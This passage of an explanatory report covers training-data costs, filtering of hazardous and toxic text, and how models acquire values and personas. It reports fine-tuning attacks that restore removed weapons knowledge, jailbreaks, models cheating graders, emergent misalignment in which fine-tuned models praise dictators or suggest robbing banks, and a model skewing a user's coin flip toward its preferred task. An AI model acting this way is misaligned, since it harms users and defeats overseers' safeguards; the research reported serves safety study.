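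These figures are also less reliable than they look. The FineWeb-Edu figure comes from matching a model trained on 300 billion tokens with one trained on 38 billion, both far less than the roughly 15 trillion Meta used for its smallest Llama 3 model. The Olmo 3 figure compares it with another company's model, Alibaba's Qwen 3, so it combines the effect of the data with the effects of every other difference between the models. According to the article, results from small trials may not carry over perfectly to a full run.

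Even so, a company would be foolish to ignore a multiplier of 2, let alone 6. Some developers already use a lot of compute to improve their training data. The SYNTH project used about 95 per cent of its compute to make and check data. Arcee AI, an American start-up, sought both quality and quantity, using more than a million GPU-hours to generate over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for its Trinity models, nearly half of their training text.

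### What developers buy

Spending on data has also moved towards post-training. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI improved its main models for 18 months entirely through post-training on the same base model, GPT-4o, using tasks and feedback rather than more web pages. This was partly because of problems with its pretraining, which it has since fixed.

AI developers now typically buy task environments, which are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a code repository, where a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores the results. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered prices from 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. Contracts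 often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive rights, which suggests that good tasks are worth a lot to them in competing with each other.

The interviewees' first requirement was that a model shouldn't be able to get a high score by cheating, for example by looking up the solution in later versions of the code. The second was that tasks should be the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. Buyers therefore want the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Meeting both requirements takes repeated checking by skilled people, and suppliers told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while producing more was their main bottleneck.

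Developers pay more for good tasks because bad ones waste compute. Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during reinforcement learning. Suppose that half of all $200 tasks are useless, while $1,000 tasks nearly always work. A useful task then costs $5,200 from the cheap supplier, including the compute wasted on a useless one, and $3,400 from the expensive supplier. The failure rates here are invented, and Mechanize, as a seller, has an interest in this argument, but the logic holds whenever compute costs much more than the task. Expensive compute therefore gives a company a reason to be selective, which is the reverse of the usual argument about incentives.

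Similar prices are common in China. 硅星人Pro reports that a single record of how someone used an application sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a full record of a piece of office work for around 10,000 yuan. Some suppliers seek out bankrupt companies to buy their old emails, chats and business files, then use these to recreate the company as a practice environment. One training team said that 10,000 to 100,000 sufficiently good examples can make a model quite strong in a specialised field. That number of examples would be negligible in pretraining.

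The totals are large by most standards and small beside the cost of compute.

| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, planned spending on training models | $32 billion | 2026 |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure | nearly $10 billion | third quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic, task environments, under discussion | over $1 billion | a year from September 2025 |
| Surge AI, revenue | about $1.2 billion | 2024 |
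| Mercor, revenue from AI model developers | about $560 million | first half of 2026 |

The Decoder reported OpenAI's plan, and the news site The Information reported Anthropic's discussions, as cited by Barber and Denain. Surge AI and Mercor hire professionals such as doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade training material. Surge's revenue figure comes from its founder, who gave it to *Forbes*. Mercor's revenue is better documented. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarises a report by The Information based on one of Mercor's financial documents. Mercor took in $614 million in those six months, more than in the whole of 2025. About 91 per cent of it came from developers of AI models, and about two thirds went to Mercor's contractors.

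That two thirds is roughly $410 million. Even if contractors had earned only $20 an hour, it would have paid for 20 million hours, enough to read 0.4 trillion tokens once. Developers are spending hundreds of millions of dollars on human judgement, but they apply it to small amounts of specially written material, where an hour of an expert's time can determine whether a task is sound or useless.

Mercor's own statements need more caution. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive announced $750 million of new investment at a valuation of $20 billion and argued that AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it (Foody, 2026). The company has also estimated that developers have obtained only 2 to 5 per cent of the data they need. No outsider can check this figure, and it would serve the commercial interests of any data supplier.

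Company accounts don't show how much developers spend on data overall. Epoch AI broke down spending at three developers, using press reports for Anthropic and share prospectuses for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Compute for research and training accounted for 42 per cent of Anthropic's spending in 2025, 45 per cent of MiniMax's and 59 per cent of Z.ai's. None of the three breakdowns had a separate line for data. The cost of filtering data is split between staff, for the engineers who build the filters, and compute, for the chips that run them. At MiniMax, everything other than compute and staff came to 27 per cent of spending, so bought-in data can't have cost more than that and probably cost much less.

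In some forecasts, spending on training data falls. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes internal documents in which OpenAI expected to pay $500 million for training data in one year and $200 million a year after that. Lambert similarly thought that companies would always buy more chips instead of data if they could, and that synthetic text would gradually replace human work. It did replace simpler work, such as writing sample answers to ordinary questions. But Mercor's growth suggests that demand for difficult material has so far risen faster than demand for easy material has fallen.

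More money doesn't reliably buy better work, either. Santy and colleagues cite an experiment with preschool children who liked drawing. Those who had been promised a reward drew less in their free time afterwards, and their pictures were slightly worse. Santy and colleagues argue that paid data platforms have the same problem. The platforms split work into tiny tasks to get more done, workers lose interest and take shortcuts, and the platforms respond with tighter control and more pay. The easiest shortcut is now to have a language model do the work. One researcher asked Barber and Denain how anyone could be sure that contractors weren't doing this. A developer that wants more human data quickly may therefore get worse data, however much it pays.

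### The price of "free" text

Web text is cheap because developers don't pay the people who wrote it. Kandpal and Raffel, at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write from scratch as much text as was used to train each of 64 language models from 2016 to 2024. They assumed that writers type slowly, at 30 words a minute, without pausing to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.

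At that rate, a novel costs $150 and a trillion tokens cost about $1.6 billion. For each of the 64 models, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the text with annual revenue at ten organisations that train large models. The text would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue at eight of them and more than total annual revenue at three.

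The estimate is deliberately low. The same method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its 15th edition actually cost $32 million, excluding printing. However, many people would presumably accept far less than the cost of writing their web pages again, because they wrote most of them for their own reasons and still have them after a developer makes a copy. A developer who had to pay would also use less text. The estimate is therefore better read as a measure of how far paying nothing is from any price based on labour than as an amount developers might be charged.

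If developers had to pay for each token, their incentives would change a great deal. At $1.6 billion per trillion tokens, nobody would buy a hundred pages to discard 98. Kandpal and Raffel note that developers have preferred to add training text rather than enlarge their models because scraping is "virtually free" and smaller models are cheaper to run. They estimate that training sets double in size every eight months.

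Some owners have begun to charge for their text. Kandpal and Raffel list licensing deals with Reuters, *The Atlantic*, Vox Media, the academic publisher Wiley and Reddit, though most writers still get nothing. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. Website owners are also increasingly using a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that crawlers routinely ignore the request.

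In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. If an average book has 90,000 words, that is about 2.5 cents a token, or about sixteen times Kandpal and Raffel's rate for writing the book.

The table lists these prices alongside the earlier examples. The first two rows assume a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour.

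| For one trillion tokens of training text | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|
| Choose them from 50 trillion with a small classifier | $17,000 |
| Train a 100-billion-parameter model on them | $1 million |
| Have people read them once | $1 billion |
| Have people write them, at Kandpal and Raffel's rate | $1.6 billion |
| Buy them at the settlement's price per book | $25 billion |
| Have people choose them from 50 trillion | $50 billion |

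The settlement's price of $3,000 a book is unlikely to become standard. The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use, which requires no permission, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic had also bought and scanned millions of printed books, which the judge accepted. The case made piracy expensive, but a company that buys second-hand copies for a few dollars each can still train on them for a small fraction of the settlement price. Other courts may still rule differently on whether training is fair use.

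The settlement made books more expensive, while the unsorted web cost the same as before. Books are long, edited and carefully written, and the settlement covered only about 60 billion tokens of them, or 1 per cent of what the Allen Institute used to pretrain Olmo 3. If publishers and authors can sue or sell licences and the writers of forum posts cannot, copyright raises the price of good text relative to poor text. That could push developers towards the web or synthetic text. This pressure could be decisive for a small developer, but it is weak for the largest companies, since $1.5 billion was about two weeks of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure a year later.

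### Capability per dollar

The purchases make more sense if developers want the largest gain in capability per dollar than if they simply prefer quantity. Developers run a $17,000 classifier because it saves half of a training run, but nobody hires people to read the web because that isn't worth $50 billion. A $2,000 task is worth buying when the model will use more than $2,000 of compute to practise on it. When a company runs out of its best pages, as Poolside did, loosening the filter can be the cheapest improvement left, though some would describe that as choosing quantity.

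On this reading, the capability claim from the start of the report is wrong as a general statement. It may have been closer to the truth around 2020, when the web seemed endless, filters were crude and data work had little prestige. It still holds in some cases. Compute is easier to forecast than data, so companies probably spend somewhat more of their budgets on it than they should. They also underuse human selection of ordinary text because it is slow as well as expensive. It is hard to say how large these distortions are at the leading companies, since they publish neither their data budgets nor the experiments behind them.

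Commercial incentives favour quality only when it raises a score the company tracks or pleases a paying customer. The kindness in a clumsy forum reply does neither. A developer could pay people to pick out such replies in a sample of 460,000 pages, train a classifier on their choices and run it over the whole web, for perhaps a million dollars including the experiments. A company that spends $110 million a day could easily afford this, but its staff would find it much harder to show the people in charge of the budget what the company had gained.

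## Removing, rewriting or labelling harmful text

Companies already remove some text from their training data for reasons other than capability. The developers of the Beam models removed sexual content and personal information from their pretraining data, though the *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves filters for particular harms to future work. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that by August 2025 several leading companies had mentioned filtering out harmful text, but none had given precise details of what it removed or how it checked the results. Most of the public evidence on filtering comes from researchers who trained fairly small models to study it.

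A developer who finds a harmful document can remove it, rewrite it or label it. If the document is removed, the model isn't trained to predict it and learns its contents only if they also appear elsewhere in the training data. Rewriting keeps much of the information but changes the wording and attitude. Labelling leaves the text unchanged but adds a marker, such as one meaning "bad" in front of a harmful sentence. The model still learns to predict the sentence, but it also learns that such text follows the marker. The developer can then use a marker meaning "good" to prompt the model for harmless text.

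Which of these works best depends on the kind of harm. The virology paper from the first section is dangerous because of what someone could learn from it, while the racist pamphlet might affect how the model treats people.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes an attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The researchers had no labelled examples, so they had a Claude model write harmful and harmless documents and compared several classifiers on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed documents and false alarms. Running it over a whole pretraining collection would have cost too much, but a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the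 task, scored 0.94.

The team also combined the two classifiers in a two-step filter, but models trained on the filtered text knew slightly more about weapons than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues used the small classifier alone instead. They suspect that the two-step filter did badly because real web pages differ too much from the invented ones on which Sonnet had done so well.

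They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of examples in each. The test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 33.7 per cent to 30.8 per cent, which sounds tiny. But each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would score 25 per cent by guessing. The share of knowledge that remained is therefore

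(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

Anthropic reported a "33% relative" reduction, meaning that the filter cut the model's margin over random guessing by a third. On a test of 1,000 questions, the model would give 29 fewer correct answers. Scores for general knowledge, code, prose, chemistry and biology did not fall significantly.

The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so it had little dangerous knowledge for filtering to remove. A frontier model knows far more, and the experiment can't show how much of that knowledge a filter would keep it from learning. Two thirds of the small model's dangerous knowledge also remained after filtering, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether someone could restore the missing third.

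### Putting the knowledge back

That question matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. To investigate it, O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each.

Their filter began with a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A simple program flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. In the strict version, the team removed all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9 per cent of the midtraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged midtraining documents, and the team kept nearly half of them. Because the word search had already cleared more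 than nine tenths of the documents, the classifier used less than 1 per cent of the compute needed to train a model.

A program that always picks the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the standard WMDP biology questions. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested its models without showing them the options. On this second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

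To simulate an attack, the team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for all 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had generally failed within a few hundred. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo it, but did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

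An attack of this size took about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could easily go further. O'Brien and colleagues accept this but argue that finding suitable text would be harder. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report much weaker resistance. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of a web collection, measured in tokens. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, less than a novel's worth, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialist questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured its loss on medical papers, which a model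 can lower considerably by learning their style and vocabulary. Medicine is also a broad subject that appears in many kinds of documents a filter would keep. O'Brien and colleagues therefore showed resistance to 300 million tokens only for one narrow subject and one kind of test.

Glarou and Jaggi also strengthened the filter. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the parameters to make some of the removed medical documents harder to predict. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. This multiple grew with model size, starting at three in the smallest model. But two million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the number used in pretraining.

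A simpler weakness of filtering is that models can still use information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A model that can search the web could find such a passage, although a person with the same search tool could find it too. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the passage, so the two methods work better together. Every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with such a passage in the prompt.

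### Cutting passages instead of documents

A mostly harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology, as the DETER researchers later did. A small model classified each token in context, because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. The training program then replaced each medical token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict the marker.

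They report the effect as a compute slowdown, meaning how many times less compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times, and removing tokens caused one of over 7,000 times. If compute grows with the square of model size, as it does at the Chinchilla ratio, the model with documents removed predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the model with tokens removed did about as well as one with 22 million. The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 is better read as "thousands" than as an exact multiple.

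Both kinds of filter had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging for their use at the frontier. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. Even a small rise in the rate of labelling errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by cutting more text, but the model then gets worse at everything else.

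A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data, but in Rathi and Radford's experiment this depended on how the data was filtered. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary ones. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

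Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But the filtered models were poor at distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease, so a developer could not easily get such a model to discuss one removed topic and decline another.

### The science that goes too

Dangerous and useful science share vocabulary, methods and often papers. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, performance dropped first in chemistry and biology. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. In the DETER experiments, filtering out medicine raised the largest model's loss by only 0.03 on general questions but by 0.44 on biology questions. Adding the backward steps brought the biology increase to 0.59. The weaker model is worse for legitimate researchers and for the company that hopes to sell it to them.

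Labelling hazardous text is a way to keep the science it contains. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) took fully trained models and trained them further on biology papers, with a special token in front of each hazardous sentence. They then taught the models to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and to refuse the same questions when it was absent. The company never supplies the token in normal use, and users can't unlock the answers by typing it into a question.

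The table gives their results for a model with 14 billion parameters. The second column covers biology, virology and non-scientific subjects.

| Method | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Unlearning (editing the parameters to remove knowledge) | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Marked sentences plus refusals | 17.9% | 74.2% |

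Refusal training alone produced the safest but least useful model, which refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. The model trained with marked sentences refused 33. Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the answers it is withholding. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the marked training data. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, though the correlation across 24 runs was moderate (0.54).

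The model still has the hazardous knowledge, so the method suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Lee and colleagues don't consider attackers who have the parameters. They also didn't compare the model with one that had never read the hazardous text. Chen and colleagues object to labelling in general because a user might still use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's training, to extract what it has learned. A company could instead offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to vetted scientists. Rathi and Radford think it could do so without pretraining twice, by teaching the missing material to a copy of the filtered model.

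Filtering also carries a risk that whoever controls the filter will misuse it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the political uses of alignment methods, points out that a government could use the same tools to remove references to historical events or unwelcome opinions. If it did this to a public dataset, it would also affect models whose developers didn't know about the filtering.

### Toxic text

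Researchers usually call text toxic if it is insulting, obscene, threatening or hateful. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) scored web pages with Perspective API, an automatic tool for detecting such language. They then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on the text left by filters of different strictness.

Models trained on the most strictly filtered text produced the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity, even after further training on that task. A company that wants its model to moderate a forum, or to notice that a user is bullying someone, needs this ability. Scores on ordinary question answering fell by 2.7 per cent on average when the strictest filter removed 39 per cent of the pages, though some of that drop may be due to having less text. Longpre and colleagues also did the reverse, removing the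 8 per cent of pages that were least toxic. The resulting model was the best at recognising toxicity, and its question answering scores rose by 1.7 per cent.

In this study, toxic pages were longer than average and scored higher for quality, partly because books contain both careful prose and plenty of swearing and sex. Filtering for quality made models more likely to produce toxic text. In contrast, the FineWeb team's educational filter seems to have moved models away from the language of extremist forums, so the side effects depend on how a developer defines quality.

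In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues at Harvard University asked whether toxic text might even help. They trained models of about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of fairly clean web text, adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to a quarter of the total. They then tried several ways to make each model less toxic. The table shows how toxic the models' output was, on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts about minority groups and people with disabilities.

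| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10 per cent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Asking for respectful output in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without treatment, the model whose training data included 4chan was ruder than the one trained on clean text. After any of the treatments, it was the more polite of the two, though only slightly after supervised fine-tuning.

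The largest gains came from steering. The researchers found the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes toxic text from other text, then pushed the model's activity away from that pattern as it wrote. They think this works badly in a model that has rarely seen toxic text, because the pattern overlaps with those for unrelated things, so pushing against it disturbs them too. In a toy model, the patterns for features that were rare in the training data did overlap more with others, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples of those features.

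The benefit has limits. Steering became less effective again when 4chan posts made up more than 10 per cent of the training data. Strong steering also damaged general ability more in the model trained on 4chan, raising its loss on ordinary text to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the model trained without it. Without steering, the 4chan posts gave no protection against jailbreaks, and about four in five attacks succeeded on either model. A developer who adds toxic text and then does the later training carelessly would end up with a worse model than one who had left it out.

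### Labels and rewritten pages

Labelling is a compromise for when a model needs to see bad text but shouldn't imitate it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic classifier to score each sentence of the training data for toxicity. They put a "good" marker before sentences that passed and a "bad" marker before the rest, then had the trained model write text starting from the "good" marker. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, about a thirteenth of the 0.0141 for a model trained normally on the same text.

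They ran similar experiments on personal information and on badly formatted computer code. Removing the bad text did well against the other methods in both cases, and for code it produced fewer violations than labelling did. But in both cases it also reduced general capability more than any other method they tried.

Models that saw the markers throughout pretraining also leaked less personal information (a score of 0.0013) than models that saw them only in the second half (0.0018). They held out longer against an automatic attacker that kept looking for better prompts. None was fully secure, and the attacker was still making progress after ten rounds. These models had only 124 million parameters, so the exact figures are unlikely to apply to a modern assistant.

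*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) combined removal, rewriting and labels to train models with 1.7 billion parameters. Classifiers rated the harm in each web page from 0 to 5. The team kept the pages rated 0 and had a language model rewrite those rated 1 to 3 with an explanation of what was harmful about them. The team turned the worst pages into conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses, and then rewrote these conversations as short moral lessons.

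Rewriting harmful text can lose facts as well as change the attitude towards them. In one paper's example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why the lynching was wrong. The original page named the town and the year, but neither appears in the part of the conversation that the paper prints.

All the models then received the same safety training, after which almost none of the researchers' harmful requests succeeded. To test how well this training held up, the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary mathematics problems and made harmful requests again.

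| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With warning labels as well | about 8% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues argue that the model hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe text because it had never seen any. The loss of variety may also have contributed. Each of the later additions helped, including the moral lessons, which are closer to curation for values than for safety.

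The warning labels were special tokens scattered through harmful passages. They also let a program filter the model's output as it was generated, by looking one token ahead and discarding the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a warning. Some of the final improvement may therefore come from this filtering rather than from the training text. The timing of the labels mattered, because when the team introduced them only in fine-tuning, about 30 per cent of harmful requests succeeded.

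### What a model knows and what it prefers

Removal worked well in the experiments on biology and medicine but poorly in *Safety Pretraining*. O'Brien and colleagues investigated this by running their own attacks on the *Safety Pretraining* models. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and they could still produce harmful answers when prompts included examples of such answers.

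How well removing harmful text works seems to depend on what the developer is trying to prevent. A detailed scientific fact appears in a small number of documents, and a model that has read none of them can't easily work it out. A tendency, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, doesn't depend on any particular fact. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words. If it has learned to follow instructions, it will also try to follow harmful ones, whether or not it has read anything harmful, unless it has learned to recognise the harm and decline.

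O'Brien and colleagues present this as speculation, and the comparison is imperfect. The models differed in size, training text and later training, and none of these studies removed both kinds of text from one model's training data and attacked the model in the same way. Removal also has some effect on conduct, since toxicity filters reduce toxic output. But the studies fairly consistently show that removal limits a model's knowledge more reliably than it changes its preferences. Training on bad text together with a judgement on it gave better results for preferences.

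The two findings about refusal also fit this. A model can learn to decline a whole subject without having learned anything about it, as in the medical experiment. But to decline only the dangerous questions within a subject and answer the rest, it seems to need knowledge of both the dangerous and the safe material. Most moral choices require this kind of distinction, because the same words can be cruel in one conversation and harmless in another.

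A developer that mainly wants its model to behave well may therefore gain more from adding text than from deleting it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents about AI systems and notes that this method doesn't obviously require filtering the rest of the data for alignment.

For the virology paper, the evidence favours removing the dangerous passages, at least when training a model that anyone can download. Labelling the racist pamphlet or adding a critical commentary probably does more good than removing it. The pamphlet is harder to detect with a filter, because Perspective API checks for insults, profanity and threats, and a polished author may use none of them.

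## How models pick up values from data that never states them

Text can pass on a value without arguing for anything. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment with thousands of very short machine-written stories, in which one character helps another either with a spreadsheet or through something like grief or the loss of a job. The helper always gives good advice and never says which kind of task they prefer. Only the narration hints at this preference, for instance when a helper's fingers stop mid-keystroke at the mention of a spreadsheet. Two language models checked every story, and the researchers removed any that either model flagged as stating a preference outright.

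The researchers fine-tuned an open model, Kimi-K2.6, on 4,000 stories of one type and then asked it to choose between pairs of tasks.

| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over finding comforting books or films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

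The stories were only about spreadsheets and emotional support, yet a liking for spreadsheets spread to puzzles. The dislike hardly spread.

Models could presumably pick up contempt for a group of people the same way they pick up a trivial preference about spreadsheets. The likely mechanism is text prediction. A character's dislike of spreadsheets explains why their fingers pause, so a model that represents the dislike can predict the next sentence more accurately. That representation remains in the model and can affect what it does outside stories.

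### The persona account

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, extend this idea to the whole of training in *The Persona Selection Model*. Suppose a woman in a story asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a model has to track what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and machines. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona if their values are consistent.

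On this account, post-training selects one persona, the helpful assistant, and refines it. Each training example is evidence about the assistant's character. To predict an example's effect, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that question, and expect training to make the assistant more like that character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that if developers assemble the assistant from fragments of many speakers, it inherits whatever values those fragments contain, including some that nobody intended.

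The steering that made models less toxic also works for many other traits, each with its own direction in a model's internal activity. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such directions form early in pretraining, and that directions taken from early versions of a model still steer it after post-training. We would expect this if post-training mostly adjusts characters that already exist.

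*Story Imprinting* also tested which characters influence a model most. The researchers mixed 4,000 stories about polite, helpful people with 4,000 about dismissive ones, and gave each type an odd habit: when told not to do something, one type started talking about bees and the other about crows. After training, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 per cent. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. The model had learned both habits, and the persona it was playing determined which one appeared.

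Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the account explains. The possibilities range from a neutral network whose apparent goals all belong to the characters it simulates to a network that has goals of its own and only plays the assistant. In one of their experiments, the assistant's preferences affected text written as the user, which a simple version of the account does not easily explain. They gave a Claude model an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a task Claude prefers and one it avoids. When the model completed the message, it gave the preferred result a probability of 88 per cent and the other 1 per cent. Before post-training, the model usually gave each about 50 per cent.

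### Bad code and bad character

Much of the interest in personas comes from a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues, described in Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Betley's team fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

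The most important control used nearly identical code but presented it as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The model must therefore have been learning from what the code implied about its author. An assistant that puts security holes in a customer's program is probably careless or malicious, while one that writes them for a class is being helpful.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports the same effect after training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not cause it. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asks for ten quick ways to make money. The normal model lists freelance work first, while the model trained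 on bad car advice lists robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, and subtle errors are harder to spot when checking data.

Wang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after the bad training. In ordinary web text, the feature that controlled misalignment most strongly is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that a bad character makes the wrong answers easier to predict, so training strengthens that character along with its other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents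 for the text most closely connected with the features and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Bad training also seems to weaken the assistant's good traits. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features became less active after such training, and that restoring them could realign the model.

Nadaf tested the explanation by identifying a small set of persona directions in a 14-billion-parameter model before any bad training, then blocking them throughout fine-tuning. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size changed nothing. Blocking the persona directions isn't a practical cure, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

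The size of the effect varies widely. In Nadaf's own runs with code, the security-course control didn't work. Models trained on insecure code gave bad answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the security-course version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is highly sensitive to minor features of the data. Misaligned models seemed to recover after very few good examples, but much of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models with the same rate of bad answers may be misaligned in entirely different ways. The published percentages are therefore poor predictors of the rate in any other model, but enough teams have produced broad misalignment from narrow data that the basic finding looks sound.

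Wang and colleagues found that it took a lot of bad data to make a model misaligned. They kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied how much of it was bad. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but 75 per cent of the code had to be insecure. Training on just 120 examples of secure code then removed almost all of the misalignment.

### What reward models inherit

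Post-training on 120 examples can repair a model that recommends bank robbery, but the milder leanings that pretraining leaves behind seem to be harder to remove. Some of these leanings are also in the tool that developers use to correct them.

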